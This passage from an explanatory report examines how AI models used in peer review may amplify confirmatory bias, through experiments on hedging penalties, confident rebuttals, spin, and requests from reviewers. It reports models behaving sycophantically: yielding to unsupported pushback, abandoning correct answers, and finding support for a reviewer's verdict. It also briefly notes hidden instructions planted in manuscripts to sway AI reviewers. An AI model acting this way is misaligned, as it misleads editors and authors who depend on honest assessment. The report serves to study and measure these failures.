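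This pattern matters when someone measures how much a language model changes a reviewer's judgment. If all the believers see positive results, their scores will include both biases, and a model that reduced only one of them might appear to have reduced the other. None of these experiments provides a standard figure for the gap without a model, because they used different scales and the gap varied between two journals reviewing the same paper.

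### A disputed finding about ideology

Beliefs may also affect the work that reviewers receive. Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed an experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models in total, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

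Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favor of immigration produced more positive estimates than teams against it. They traced about two-thirds of the difference to combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to count immigrants already living in a country or new arrivals. If they are right, a reviewer who doubts an ideologically convenient result has some reason to look closely at the analysis.

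Other researchers in the experiment had rated each team's design from a verbal description, without seeing its results or knowing whose it was. The ratings therefore can't reflect a preference for particular findings. On a standardized scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. The reviewers don't seem to have favored their own side's designs either, since pro-immigration teams far outnumbered anti-immigration teams and still received the lowest ratings. But lower ratings don't prove that a design was worse, because, as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge, the reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and an unconventional one can be closer to the truth.

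The central claim about ideology is much less secure. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but attributed the result to a coding error. The analysis adjusts for each team's academic disciplines. Borjas and Breznau's categories left four teams in groups of their own, with no similar team for comparison, so those teams' 80 estimates, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis, effectively dropped out. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include them, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

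Borjas and Breznau reject this account in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They call the claim of a coding error false and say that nothing in the criticism requires them to change their conclusions.

Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold for significance. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 81 of 84. These counts don't settle the argument, because each side chose which models to count, and variations on the same disputed choice don't provide independent support for it. Whether or not "error" is the right word, a conclusion that depends on how four of 71 teams are grouped is fragile, especially since only nine teams were anti-immigration to begin with. The experiment leaves open whether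 ideology influenced the results.

### Why an unexpected result can justify doubt

People can judge an unwelcome result harshly without being biased. If a study contradicts something that many good studies support, it is reasonable to suspect a mistake in the new study. MacCoun, drawing on Koehler, discusses this defense using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief.

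Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in a hypothesis and thinks 80% of studies in the field are sound. Suppose also that sound studies give the right answer 95% of the time, flawed studies give it half the time, and studies of true and false hypotheses are equally likely to be sound.

A sound study can contradict the hypothesis in two ways. The hypothesis may be true and the study wrong, or the hypothesis may be false and the study right. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. For a flawed study, the probability of a contradicting result is 0.5. The chance that a study is sound, given that it contradicts the hypothesis, is therefore:

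(0.8 × 0.14) ÷ (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.53

The same calculation for a confirming result gives 0.87. The figures are easier to follow as counts for 1,000 studies:

| Result | Sound studies | Flawed studies | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the hypothesis | 688 | 100 | 87% |
| Contradicts the hypothesis | 112 | 100 | 53% |

The reviewer can therefore reasonably doubt the contradicting study much more, even before reading its methods. A colleague who gave the hypothesis only a 10% chance would reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning, with figures of 53% for the confirming study and 87% for the contradicting one. Koehler's parapsychologists and skeptics could have disagreed to some extent without either side reasoning badly.

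The argument also applies to studies that differ in topic but have the same result. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* points out that when essentially identical studies of two treatments produce the same positive result, a reader may reasonably accept one treatment as effective and regard the other as unproven. Someone who doubted the homeopathic appetite suppressant more than the orthodox drug was therefore not necessarily being unfair.

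Under this defense, a contradicting result should also lower the reviewer's confidence in the hypothesis, in the example from 90% to 59%. A reviewer who dismisses the study and remains 90% confident is not following Bayes' rule. The defense also does not apply to undecided reviewers, because at 50% confidence in the hypothesis, the chance that the study is sound stays at 80% whatever it finds. To the extent that the orthopedic surgeons were divided about antibiotics, the defense gave them little reason to trust the no-difference version less.

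### What prior belief doesn't justify

The calculation concerns the chance that something went wrong in the study. If the methods section describes an adequate way of assigning patients to treatments, that description is adequate whether or not the treatment worked. A reviewer can say, "These methods look sound, but I still doubt the result." Lowering the methods score instead hides the real reason for the doubt, so neither the editor nor the author can answer it.

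Some reviewers might take a question about "methodology" to mean the chance that the researchers carried out the study properly. The result is then relevant, because a manuscript may not reveal a mislabeled sample or a bug in the code. But the more a reviewer learns from the manuscript itself, the less the result should matter. Suppose a careful reading raises the chance that the study is sound from 80% to 98%. That chance then becomes 99% if the result confirms the hypothesis and 93% if it contradicts it, a gap of about 6 percentage points, compared with 34 when the starting chance was 80%. Large differences in the ratings of a well-described study are therefore hard to defend even on this reading.

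Marking down the methods also risks counting the same belief twice. MacCoun's condition for the Bayesian defense is that people assess the strength of the evidence soundly and then combine it with their prior belief. Suppose the reviewer lowers their estimate of the chance that the contradicting study is sound to 53% because the result is unexpected, and then uses that lower figure to decide how much to change their mind. Their confidence in the hypothesis falls only to 76%, instead of the 59% it would reach if they counted their prior belief once.

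A reviewer who takes a deferential model's agreement for a second opinion could count the same doubt yet again.

Searching harder for errors in unwelcome papers is a more tempting policy, but it can leave flaws in welcome papers undetected. In the example, 47% of contradicting studies are flawed, compared with 13% of confirming ones, so a reviewer is more likely to find a flaw by checking a contradicting study. But each group contains 100 flawed studies. A reviewer who checked only the contradicting ones would miss half of the flawed studies, and all of those would support what the reviewer already believed.

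Unequal searching also spoils the comparison between papers, because the number of errors a reviewer reports depends on how hard the reviewer looked as well as on how many there are. The two versions of Emerson's manuscript contained the same five errors, but an editor who counted the errors reviewers reported would have concluded that the no-difference version was about twice as bad. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, argues that people usually make reasonable use of evidence once they have it, but are worse at deciding what evidence to look for. They tend to stop looking when they have enough to accept a hypothesis. A reviewer who stops checking once a paper seems convincing has the same problem.

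An editor may still want extra checks on a surprising claim when a mistake would be especially harmful. This is a decision about risk, and the editor can make it openly. Under MacCoun's simple rule, the threshold for accepting a claim is the harm from accepting a false one, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from rejecting a true one. If accepting a false claim is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold is 75%. In the example, the contradicting study is only 41% likely to be right, so the reviewer shouldn't accept its conclusion yet.

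MacCoun stresses that this reasoning applies to yes-or-no decisions and doesn't justify different readings of how strong the evidence is. It doesn't automatically justify rejecting the paper, either. A journal can publish a study because the work is competent and informative, without treating its conclusion as established.

The reviewer's 90% confidence often comes from published papers, and Bishop shows how misleading those can be. Suppose ten studies each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and three find an effect while seven don't. If the effect was as likely as not at the start, all ten results together put the odds at about 13 to 1 against it. If four of the null results are never published, the remaining six studies put the odds at nearly 40 to 1 in favor. A reviewer who had read every published study would sincerely believe in the effect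 and have a Bayesian argument for distrusting the next null result.

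## Checking whether the model defers to the author

A model that reviews a manuscript receives the author's opinion of the evidence along with the evidence. If the model gives weight to that opinion, its review will partly reflect what the author already believed about the hypothesis. Researchers have tested this by changing how a paper presents a study, or how its author answers criticism, without changing the study itself. The models' scores usually changed. It is harder to say when the change was a mistake, because cautious wording can be a sign of weak evidence and a confident reply can correct a bad review.

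### What an author controls besides the evidence

Authors decide how confidently to word each claim. "Rewards reduced interest" and "the results suggest that rewards may have reduced interest" can describe the same table. Linguists call words such as "may" and "suggest" hedges, and words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates" boosters.

The author can lead the abstract with the most favorable result and leave others out. The author's account of earlier research can make a field look promising or exhausted, which affects how important the new study seems. The author can also reply to criticism. Unlike the other kinds of framing, a reply addresses the model's own judgment and comes after the model has already given a score.

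Medical researchers call reporting that overstates a treatment's benefits "spin." *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials with no statistically significant effect on their main outcome. An author who expected a treatment to work can therefore give readers the impression that it did, even when the trial failed to show it.

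Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. A venue can ban this tampering and search for it, but it can't ban framing, because every paper has some.

### Four tests on the same 100 papers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of tests in *When AI reviews science*. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 from each of the conference's four outcomes (rejection, acceptance as a poster, and two higher grades of acceptance). After removing anything that identified the authors, they had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score each paper from 0 to 10. They then changed one thing at a time and compared the new score with the original.

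| Change | Gemini 2.5 (95% interval) | GPT 5.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious wording | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Neutral wording | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
| Bold wording | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |
| Confident reply without evidence | +0.42 (0.35 to 0.48) | +0.65 (0.58 to 0.71) |
| Favorable summary of the field | +0.16 (0.02 to 0.29) | +0.03 (−0.11 to 0.16) |
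| Unfavorable summary of the field | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.10) | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.17) |
| Paper attributed to a leading laboratory | +0.21 (0.12 to 0.29) | +0.29 (0.21 to 0.38) |
| Paper attributed to a lesser-known institution | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) |

Cautious wording lowered both models' scores. Wang and colleagues describe the scores for bold wording as nearly identical to the originals, but their figures show small, statistically significant drops. For GPT 5.1, bold wording lowered scores almost as much as cautious wording did. That doesn't look like a simple preference for confident authors. A reviewer who compared the wording with the evidence would also give exaggerated claims lower scores.

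The summaries of the field had small effects that depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 responded only to the favorable summary and GPT 5.1 only to the unfavorable one. The researchers supplied these summaries separately from the manuscript, to imitate a system that looks up related work before reviewing. An author's own account of the field might have a different effect, since a model could discount it as self-interested.

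The largest drop came from a sentence attributing the paper to a lesser-known institution. This is prestige bias, which Huber and colleagues also found in human reviewers. A venue can largely avoid it by withholding authors' names and affiliations from the model, but the venue can't withhold their wording.

To test replies, the researchers generated a confident rebuttal that disputed the model's criticisms without offering new evidence. The average score rose by 0.53, and no paper's score fell. Wang and colleagues report in their text that 81% of papers scored higher and in a caption that 89% did, without explaining the difference.

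This looks like deference, but the test lacks two comparisons. Wang and colleagues report no test with a reply that contained evidence, so we can't tell whether the models gave a good answer more credit than an empty one. They also report no condition in which the model scored the paper again without a reply. Random variation can't explain the result, because it would have lowered some scores too, but models may tend to give higher scores the second time.

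A reply can also justify a higher score without adding evidence if it points to something in the paper that the model missed. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the models' original criticisms were sound.

### Hedging in newer models

Google and OpenAI have since replaced both of those models. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested six others, including the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident version and a hedged version of each paper, under instructions to preserve every claim, number and citation. Each reviewing model then scored the two versions separately on a scale from 1 to 10.

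| Model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average, original | Average, confident | Average, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
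| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models scored the hedged version below both the original and the confident version. Only two models scored the confident version above the original, and two others scored it below. The main effect therefore seems to be a penalty for hedging, as in Wang's tests, with little or no reward for extra confidence.

The researchers also rewrote the papers in English typical of native or non-native speakers, and the results support this reading. Those versions averaged about the same as the confident ones on every model, and only the hedged versions stood out. Rewriting can also affect scores by itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored all the rewritten papers at least half a point below the originals, so comparing a hedged version with the original would make the model's penalty for hedging look more than three times as large as it was.

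The difference would have changed the recommendation for some papers. With a threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Some of these reversals are noise, because models don't give the same paper the same score every time. When the same model compared native and non-native English, 7.5% of papers passed only in native English and 8.5% only in non-native English. The much larger imbalance between the confident and hedged versions suggests a preference for confident wording.

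Each model also gave separate scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Confident wording raised the soundness, significance and evidence scores on all six models. Native-sounding English had a consistent effect only on clarity, and only for four models. The effect of confidence is more worrying for editors, because a soundness score looks like a judgment of the study itself. Mahoney's reviewers likewise gave identical methods a lower score when they disliked the result.

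The experiment's main weakness is that the hedged versions hedge far more than most papers do. The original papers averaged 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. Few authors hedge nine times as much as usual, so the penalty for an ordinarily cautious paper is probably smaller than the one measured. The hedged versions also scored lowest on an automated check of factual agreement with the originals, at 0.895 out of 1 against 0.965 for the confident versions. Removing the hedges and boosters raised their score only to 0.935, so a few claims may have changed along with the tone.

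Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the average human score more closely than individual human reviewers did, yet it had the most lopsided preference for confident wording. A committee that chose a model for its agreement with past reviews would therefore not have screened out this preference.

### What the abstract can do

The study by Yun and colleagues comes closest to testing how an author's belief in a hypothesis affects a model. It used 30 abstracts that overstated the benefit of treatments in cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcomes. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A". Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients.

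Human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial when they read the spun abstract. The difference was larger for all 22 models. Because the labels hid the treatments' identities, the models couldn't have relied on what they had learned in training about a particular drug.

Many of the models could recognize spin when asked about it directly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly. But when rating the treatments, even the models that classified more than 80% correctly were more affected by spin than the experts were. So a tool builder can't show that a model resists an author's framing by asking it whether a text is slanted.

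The spun and neutral versions can differ in content as well as wording. In one pair that Yun and colleagues print in full, the neutral version includes unfavorable results that the spun version omits, and those results should affect a reader's judgment. But the human experts read the same pairs, so the missing information doesn't explain why the models' judgments shifted more than theirs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

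More recent studies used whole papers. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reword the abstract alone that would raise a model's score. They found a statistically significant increase for about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers. Since they counted the best of three attempts at a 5% significance level, chance could explain an increase in up to about 15% of the papers, but not in 38%.

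The average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini include only the papers for which the search succeeded. They show what a determined author might achieve, but they overstate how much the wording of a typical abstract matters. On 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, the search succeeded for four with Gemini and one with GPT, and one success in 20 is what chance would produce. Where scores rose, soundness and contribution rose more than presentation, even though presentation is the score that rewording could most reasonably improve.

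In a similar test in *Review Arcade* (2026), automated superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. Scores also rose in an early experiment with GPT-4o when Li, Hu and colleagues added exaggerated claims (*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, 2025), but they used a single paper and scored each version only five times.

### What happens after a reply

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) simulated a fuller exchange in *ReviewerToo*, using 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, several reviewing personalities, such as an "empiricist" that gave the most weight to experiments. An AI "author" then replied to the reviews. Unlike Wang's rebuttals, these replies had to cite the reviewers' claims or the research literature, and they could promise revisions.

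After reading the replies, the model's decisions matched the conference's less well. For the three main personalities, the F1 score, which measures how well the model identified both accepted and rejected papers, fell from between 68 and 72 to between 60 and 64, out of 100. Sahu and colleagues also print two columns of error rates, but these fit the reported accuracy only if they are really the shares of papers that the model classified correctly. Read that way, they give the following errors:

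| Personality | Rejected papers the model accepted, before reply | After reply | Accepted papers the model rejected, before reply | After reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 32% | 56% | 24% | 12% |
| Pedagogical | 11% | 50% | 51% | 24% |
| Empiricist | 13% | 52% | 55% | 27% |

The replies rescued some good papers, but they helped papers that the conference had rejected even more. Sahu and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause. This is plausible because useful clarifications should have made the model better at telling the two groups apart. But the conference made its decisions after real exchanges with the authors, which an AI-written reply can't reproduce. The experiment also never had the model reconsider a paper without a reply.

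Human reviewers also raise scores after rebuttals, and they should when the rebuttal is good. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of real reviews, found that replies with evidence-backed clarifications were more likely to raise a score than vague or generic defenses. A model that raised scores equally for both kinds of reply would be worse than the reviewers it assisted at telling good rebuttals from weak ones. Wang's experiment can't show whether a model makes this distinction, because it used only one kind of reply.

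### Giving in or correcting a mistake

Research on pushback in general distinguishes between a model giving in when a user disputes its answer and a model noticing a real mistake. Older tests often counted both as sycophancy. Wang and colleagues cite one such test, SycEval, in which models showed sycophancy in 58% of cases. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this figure includes wrong answers that became right. Only about 15% of cases went from right to wrong.

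Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already answered, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. For each challenge, they also ran a control, which was the same conversation without that line. The difference between the two measures the effect of the pushback.

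On arithmetic questions, a simple count of changed answers would have missed a large difference between two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and under pressure it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when a user confidently asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

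On moral questions, a model's tendency to follow a user who stated the opposite opinion barely predicted its tendency to yield to one who merely disputed its answer. Models were much more likely to yield when they had started out undecided, although Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its position even then. If the same holds in peer review, an author's reply would have the most influence on papers near the acceptance threshold. But Wang and colleagues found that scores rose about equally for the best papers and the rejected ones.

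Two other studies reached different conclusions about whether it helps to challenge a model without giving it any information. In *Not One Belief* (2026), such challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't help them fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that they can prompt a model to correct itself if it can reason at some length before answering. A chair who asks only for a revised number may therefore see more deference than one who lets the model re-examine the paper first.

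None of these experiments on pushback used manuscripts. They make it likely that models differ greatly in how they handle a rebuttal, but they don't show how Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would respond to an author. A test of one kind of framing also can't replace a test of another, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected itself well under pushback in arithmetic but strongly preferred confidently worded papers.

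### From the author's belief to the reviewer's bias

Deferring to an author differs from confirmatory bias, because the author may not share the reviewer's beliefs. But deference could have a similar effect if authors write more confidently when their results support the prevailing view. This seems likely, since authors who contradict that view can expect more resistance and have good reason to be careful. A model that penalizes hedging would then favor papers that confidently confirm the prevailing view, even if the hypothesis itself had no effect on its judgments.

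Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of papers supporting the prevailing view and three-quarters of papers contradicting it are heavily hedged. A model takes 0.4 points off each heavily hedged paper, and reviewers adopt the change in full. Supporting papers then lose 0.1 points on average, and contradicting papers lose 0.3. If a reviewer who holds the prevailing view originally scored supporting papers 1 point higher on average, the gap grows to 1.2 points, an amplification ratio of 1.2. If a reviewer who rejects that view originally scored contradicting papers 1 point higher, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points, a ratio of 0.8.

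The same model would thus strengthen the majority's bias and weaken the minority's. Confirmatory bias would increase overall on a committee where most people hold the prevailing view. Papers that report failures could face a second disadvantage, since *LLM-REVal* (2025) suggests that models may also give lower scores to work whose main contribution is to expose risks or limitations.

This argument is weakest in its assumption about who hedges. Neither Wang nor Macharla Vasu varied the direction of the results. To test the link, researchers would first have to measure hedging in real papers that support a hypothesis and in real papers that contradict it.

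### When hedging is information

The models may have penalized hedged wording because it can reveal an author's doubts. Authors know things about their studies that the manuscript doesn't fully convey, such as how fragile an effect was or how many analyses they tried, so a reader can reasonably infer doubt from a phrase like "may suggest". In both experiments the researchers had added the hedges, so the wording carried no such information, but the models had no way to detect this. Penalizing hedges might still help a model review real submissions. The more a paper discloses about its methods and data, though, the weaker this explanation becomes, as with the Bayesian defense of doubting an unexpected result.

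An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the evidence and the wording independently. Each study would have a strong and a weak version, such as a large and a small sample, each written in both confident and hedged wording. If a model treats hedging as information, the penalty for hedging should shrink when the evidence is plainly strong, and confident claims about weak evidence should lose points. If the model is deferring to the author, confident wording should raise the weak study's score as well.

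The existing results only hint at an answer. Bold wording lowered scores slightly in Wang's tests, which fits a model that checks claims against evidence. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a significant penalty for hedging on all six models among accepted papers, and on five of the six among rejected papers. If acceptance is a rough sign of strong evidence, then under the charitable explanation the penalty should have been clearly smaller for accepted papers, and it wasn't. Acceptance also depends on novelty and importance, though, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

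Outside peer review, models can sometimes weigh evidence without being swayed by framing. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model on debate questions whose wording presupposed an answer. When the model reasoned step by step, the wording had almost no effect, and the model's agreement rose with supporting evidence and fell with opposing evidence. A similar test with manuscripts should include human reviewers, because Mahoney's comparison of slanted discussion sections was too small to give a good human baseline for how much models penalize hedging.

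## Checking whether the model defers to the reviewer

A reviewer's request to a model can carry confirmatory bias, because it may depend on whether the reviewer likes the finding. Researchers have measured several steps in this process separately, but searches of preprints found no experiment that both gave a model a reviewer's opinion and reversed the direction of the paper's result.

### One unwelcome finding

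Suppose a reviewer believes that homework improves children's test scores and receives a paper reporting that it doesn't. She skims the methods, doubts the result, and gives the manuscript to a model. She tells it that the paper is weak and the sample is small, and asks it to write up the main problems.

The model returns four paragraphs of criticism: the sample is small, the study lasted only one school year, the authors didn't measure how much parents helped, and the results may not apply in other countries. All four points could be true, but they could also apply to most studies that found a benefit from homework, including some she has recommended for publication. She recognizes her own doubt in the first paragraph, finds three new reasons for it in the others, and submits the review. The editor receives four specific criticisms without seeing the one-line verdict that prompted them.

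If the paper had reported that homework helps, she might have asked for a balanced review, or for help polishing a favorable one. The model could therefore lead her to treat the two papers more differently, even if it stated nothing false and had no bias of its own about homework.

### Expanding a judgment into a review

*Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) presents a tool designed to turn a reviewer's short judgment, such as "the novelty is weak," into full comments that draw on the paper under review. The aim is to save reviewers time while keeping them responsible for the verdict. A model first lists two to five angles that the judgment might imply, then writes a separate comment for each. The reviewer can accept a comment, reject it or ask for changes.

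Six doctoral students with reviewing experience tried the tool on 14 papers and entered 81 judgments. The entries averaged 17.5 words, and 45.7% contained only a topic and whether it was a strength or a weakness. The students accepted the tool's comment immediately in 72.8% of cases, accepted it after changes in 11.1%, and rejected it in the rest. About a quarter of the dozen or so rejections followed an entry that expressed uncertainty or asked a question. Lu and colleagues conclude that reviewers should enter clear, definitive judgments. That is sensible advice for this tool, but it means a reviewer with an open question gets less help than one who has already decided.

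The study never tests what happens when the reviewer's judgment is wrong. The tool checks whether a comment addresses the judgment, is specific enough, offers supporting evidence and explains its reasoning, but not whether the paper contains evidence against the judgment. If a comment cites something that isn't in the paper, the model is instructed to keep the judgment and find better evidence for it, although the invented evidence could be a sign that the judgment is mistaken. In a simulation with judgments taken from real reviews, gpt-oss-120b got a second attempt at 35 comments that had failed the evidence check, and 24 then passed. The evidence check can also exempt complaints that something is missing from the paper, even though a model could search the manuscript for it.

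The measure of success has a similar limitation. Lu and colleagues had a model predict the reviewer's scores from the finished comments. When gpt-oss-120b had the reviewer's judgments to work from, the share of overall scores predicted to within half a point rose from 67% to 77%. This is a good result if the tool is meant to express what the reviewer thinks, but a faithful expansion of a mistaken judgment would also count as a success. One student said the tool helped to validate straightforward judgments quickly, but a process that only looks for support can't validate a judgment.

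### Orders to be critical

*Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2025) tested a blunter request. Three models, all since superseded, reviewed 400 papers from ICLR and from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The researchers then asked them to review the same papers again, recommend rejection and give a low score.

On the ICLR papers, GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 5.54 to 4.03 out of 10, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 4.48 to 3.10. The scores also bunched together. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores dropped from 1.11 to 0.44, so most papers got about a 3 whatever their quality. An editor could have learned very little from the scores.

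These models were obeying an explicit order, which is different from drifting toward an opinion. The researchers also didn't test a reviewer's order to accept, so the drop doesn't show how far apart the scores would be for papers the reviewer liked and disliked. They did test hiding text in the manuscripts that asked for strong acceptance while the reviewer still asked for rejection. GPT-4o mini's average on the ICLR papers recovered only to 4.54, and neither Gemini model's scores changed significantly. Lu and colleagues likewise found that hidden text affected models less when they had the reviewer's judgments. Giving a model the reviewer's view may protect it from a manipulative author, but it also exposes the model to the reviewer's bias.

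The nearest thing to a direct test comes from outside peer review. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave an unnamed model summaries of four invented studies. One had found a real effect. Another had found an apparent effect that disappeared after a check for a confound, another cause that could explain it. The other two had found no effect, one with enough data to have detected it and one with too little. The researchers paired each summary with each of four kinds of request and collected 30 responses per pair. A second model then checked whether each response drew the right conclusion.

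| Responses with a wrong conclusion | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to find something significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, enough data | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No effect, too little data | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When the model dismissed the real effect, it usually pointed to features that were really there, such as the sample size or effects that looked suspiciously uniform, and treated them as reasons for distrust. This is much like the homework review, where every criticism has some basis but the overall conclusion is wrong.

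Most of the responses behind the 100% figure refused to claim the effect the user wanted, but went too far the other way and called the study good evidence that no effect existed. Only five of the 480 responses made a result sound better than it was. This model therefore gave way to demands for criticism far more than to demands for good news. If models reviewing papers behave the same way, they would mostly hurt papers the reviewer dislikes and do little to help those the reviewer likes.

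The 97% and 7% figures don't show that the model went easier on null results, because a harsh critic and a fair one reach the same conclusion when a study really found no effect. The experiment also varied whether there was an effect, not whether the finding matched anyone's belief. Finally, the requests came from someone who described "a study I ran" and demanded that the model focus only on weaknesses, which few reviewers would do.

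### Opinions without an order

Sharma and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023, showed that mentioning an opinion can be enough to change a model's answer, so a reviewer who does this may not get the fair assessment they expect. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) recounts that the researchers added signs of the user's beliefs or preferences to their requests, and that even weakly expressed beliefs moved the answers toward agreement. They also found that people comparing answers often preferred agreement to a truthful correction, which supports the view that training on human preferences encourages deference.

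The best recent measurements are in *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026). The researchers wrote about 11,000 requests concerning 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim, and tested 18 models. Other models estimated how confident each user and each answer sounded. The score is how far an answer moves per unit change in the user's confidence, times 100. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score 0, and one whose answers moved as far as the user's confidence would score 100. The calculation uses log-odds, a scale on which a change near certainty counts for more than the same change in probability near 50%.

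| Model (August 2026) | User asks a question | User assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models deferred more when the user assigned a task than in conversation. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. In one, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A reviewer who asks a model to write up a paper's weaknesses likewise assumes that the paper is weak. A low deference score in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model won't defer when reviewers use it for writing.

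*Sweet Talkers* also cites an apparently conflicting result from Kim and Khashabi, who found in 2025 that models deferred more when feedback was conversational than when the exchange was set up as an evaluation. The two findings are compatible if deference depends on whether the request assumes an answer. "Is this sample large enough?" and "Explain why this sample is too small" both give the model a task, but only the second includes the conclusion.

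The scores are better for ranking models than for predicting what would happen in a review. They concern general claims, not manuscripts, and their size depends on which model does the estimating. When GPT-5.4-mini was the only estimator, every model's score for tasks was 6 to 34 points higher than when Gemini 3 Flash was.

As with an author's reply, it isn't always a mistake for the model to move toward the user's view. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a user's remark may contain valid evidence. Even a bare "I'm not convinced" from a specialist could be weak evidence against a paper. But the model can't tell whether the doubt came from the methods or from dislike of the result, so it could reasonably give weight to an apparent expert's doubt and still pass on that expert's bias.

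### Calculating the amplification ratio

Simple algebra shows when deference would strengthen confirmatory bias. Let *b* be the reviewer's score gap between papers that match their beliefs and papers that contradict them. The model copies a share *d* of that gap and may add a gap of its own, *c*, which is positive if the model favors the same findings as the reviewer and negative if it favors the opposite ones. The gap in the model's assessments is *db* + *c*.

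If the reviewer's final score gives a weight of *w* to the model and 1 − *w* to the reviewer's own judgment, the gap with the model's help is:

(1 − *w*)*b* + *w*(*db* + *c*)

Dividing by *b*, the gap without help, gives the amplification ratio:

(1 − *w*) + *w*(*d* + *c*/*b*)

Mahoney's reviewers recommended the supportive paper 1.4 points more favorably than the contrary one, so 1.4 can serve as *b*. The other numbers below are hypothetical, with the reviewer giving the model half the weight (*w* = 0.5).

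| Model | Share copied (*d*) | Own gap (*c*) | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copies half the reviewer's gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Copies all of it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies all of it and leans the same way | 1 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| Copies all of it but leans the other way | 1 | −0.7 | 0.75 |
| Ignores the reviewer but has an equal bias | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |

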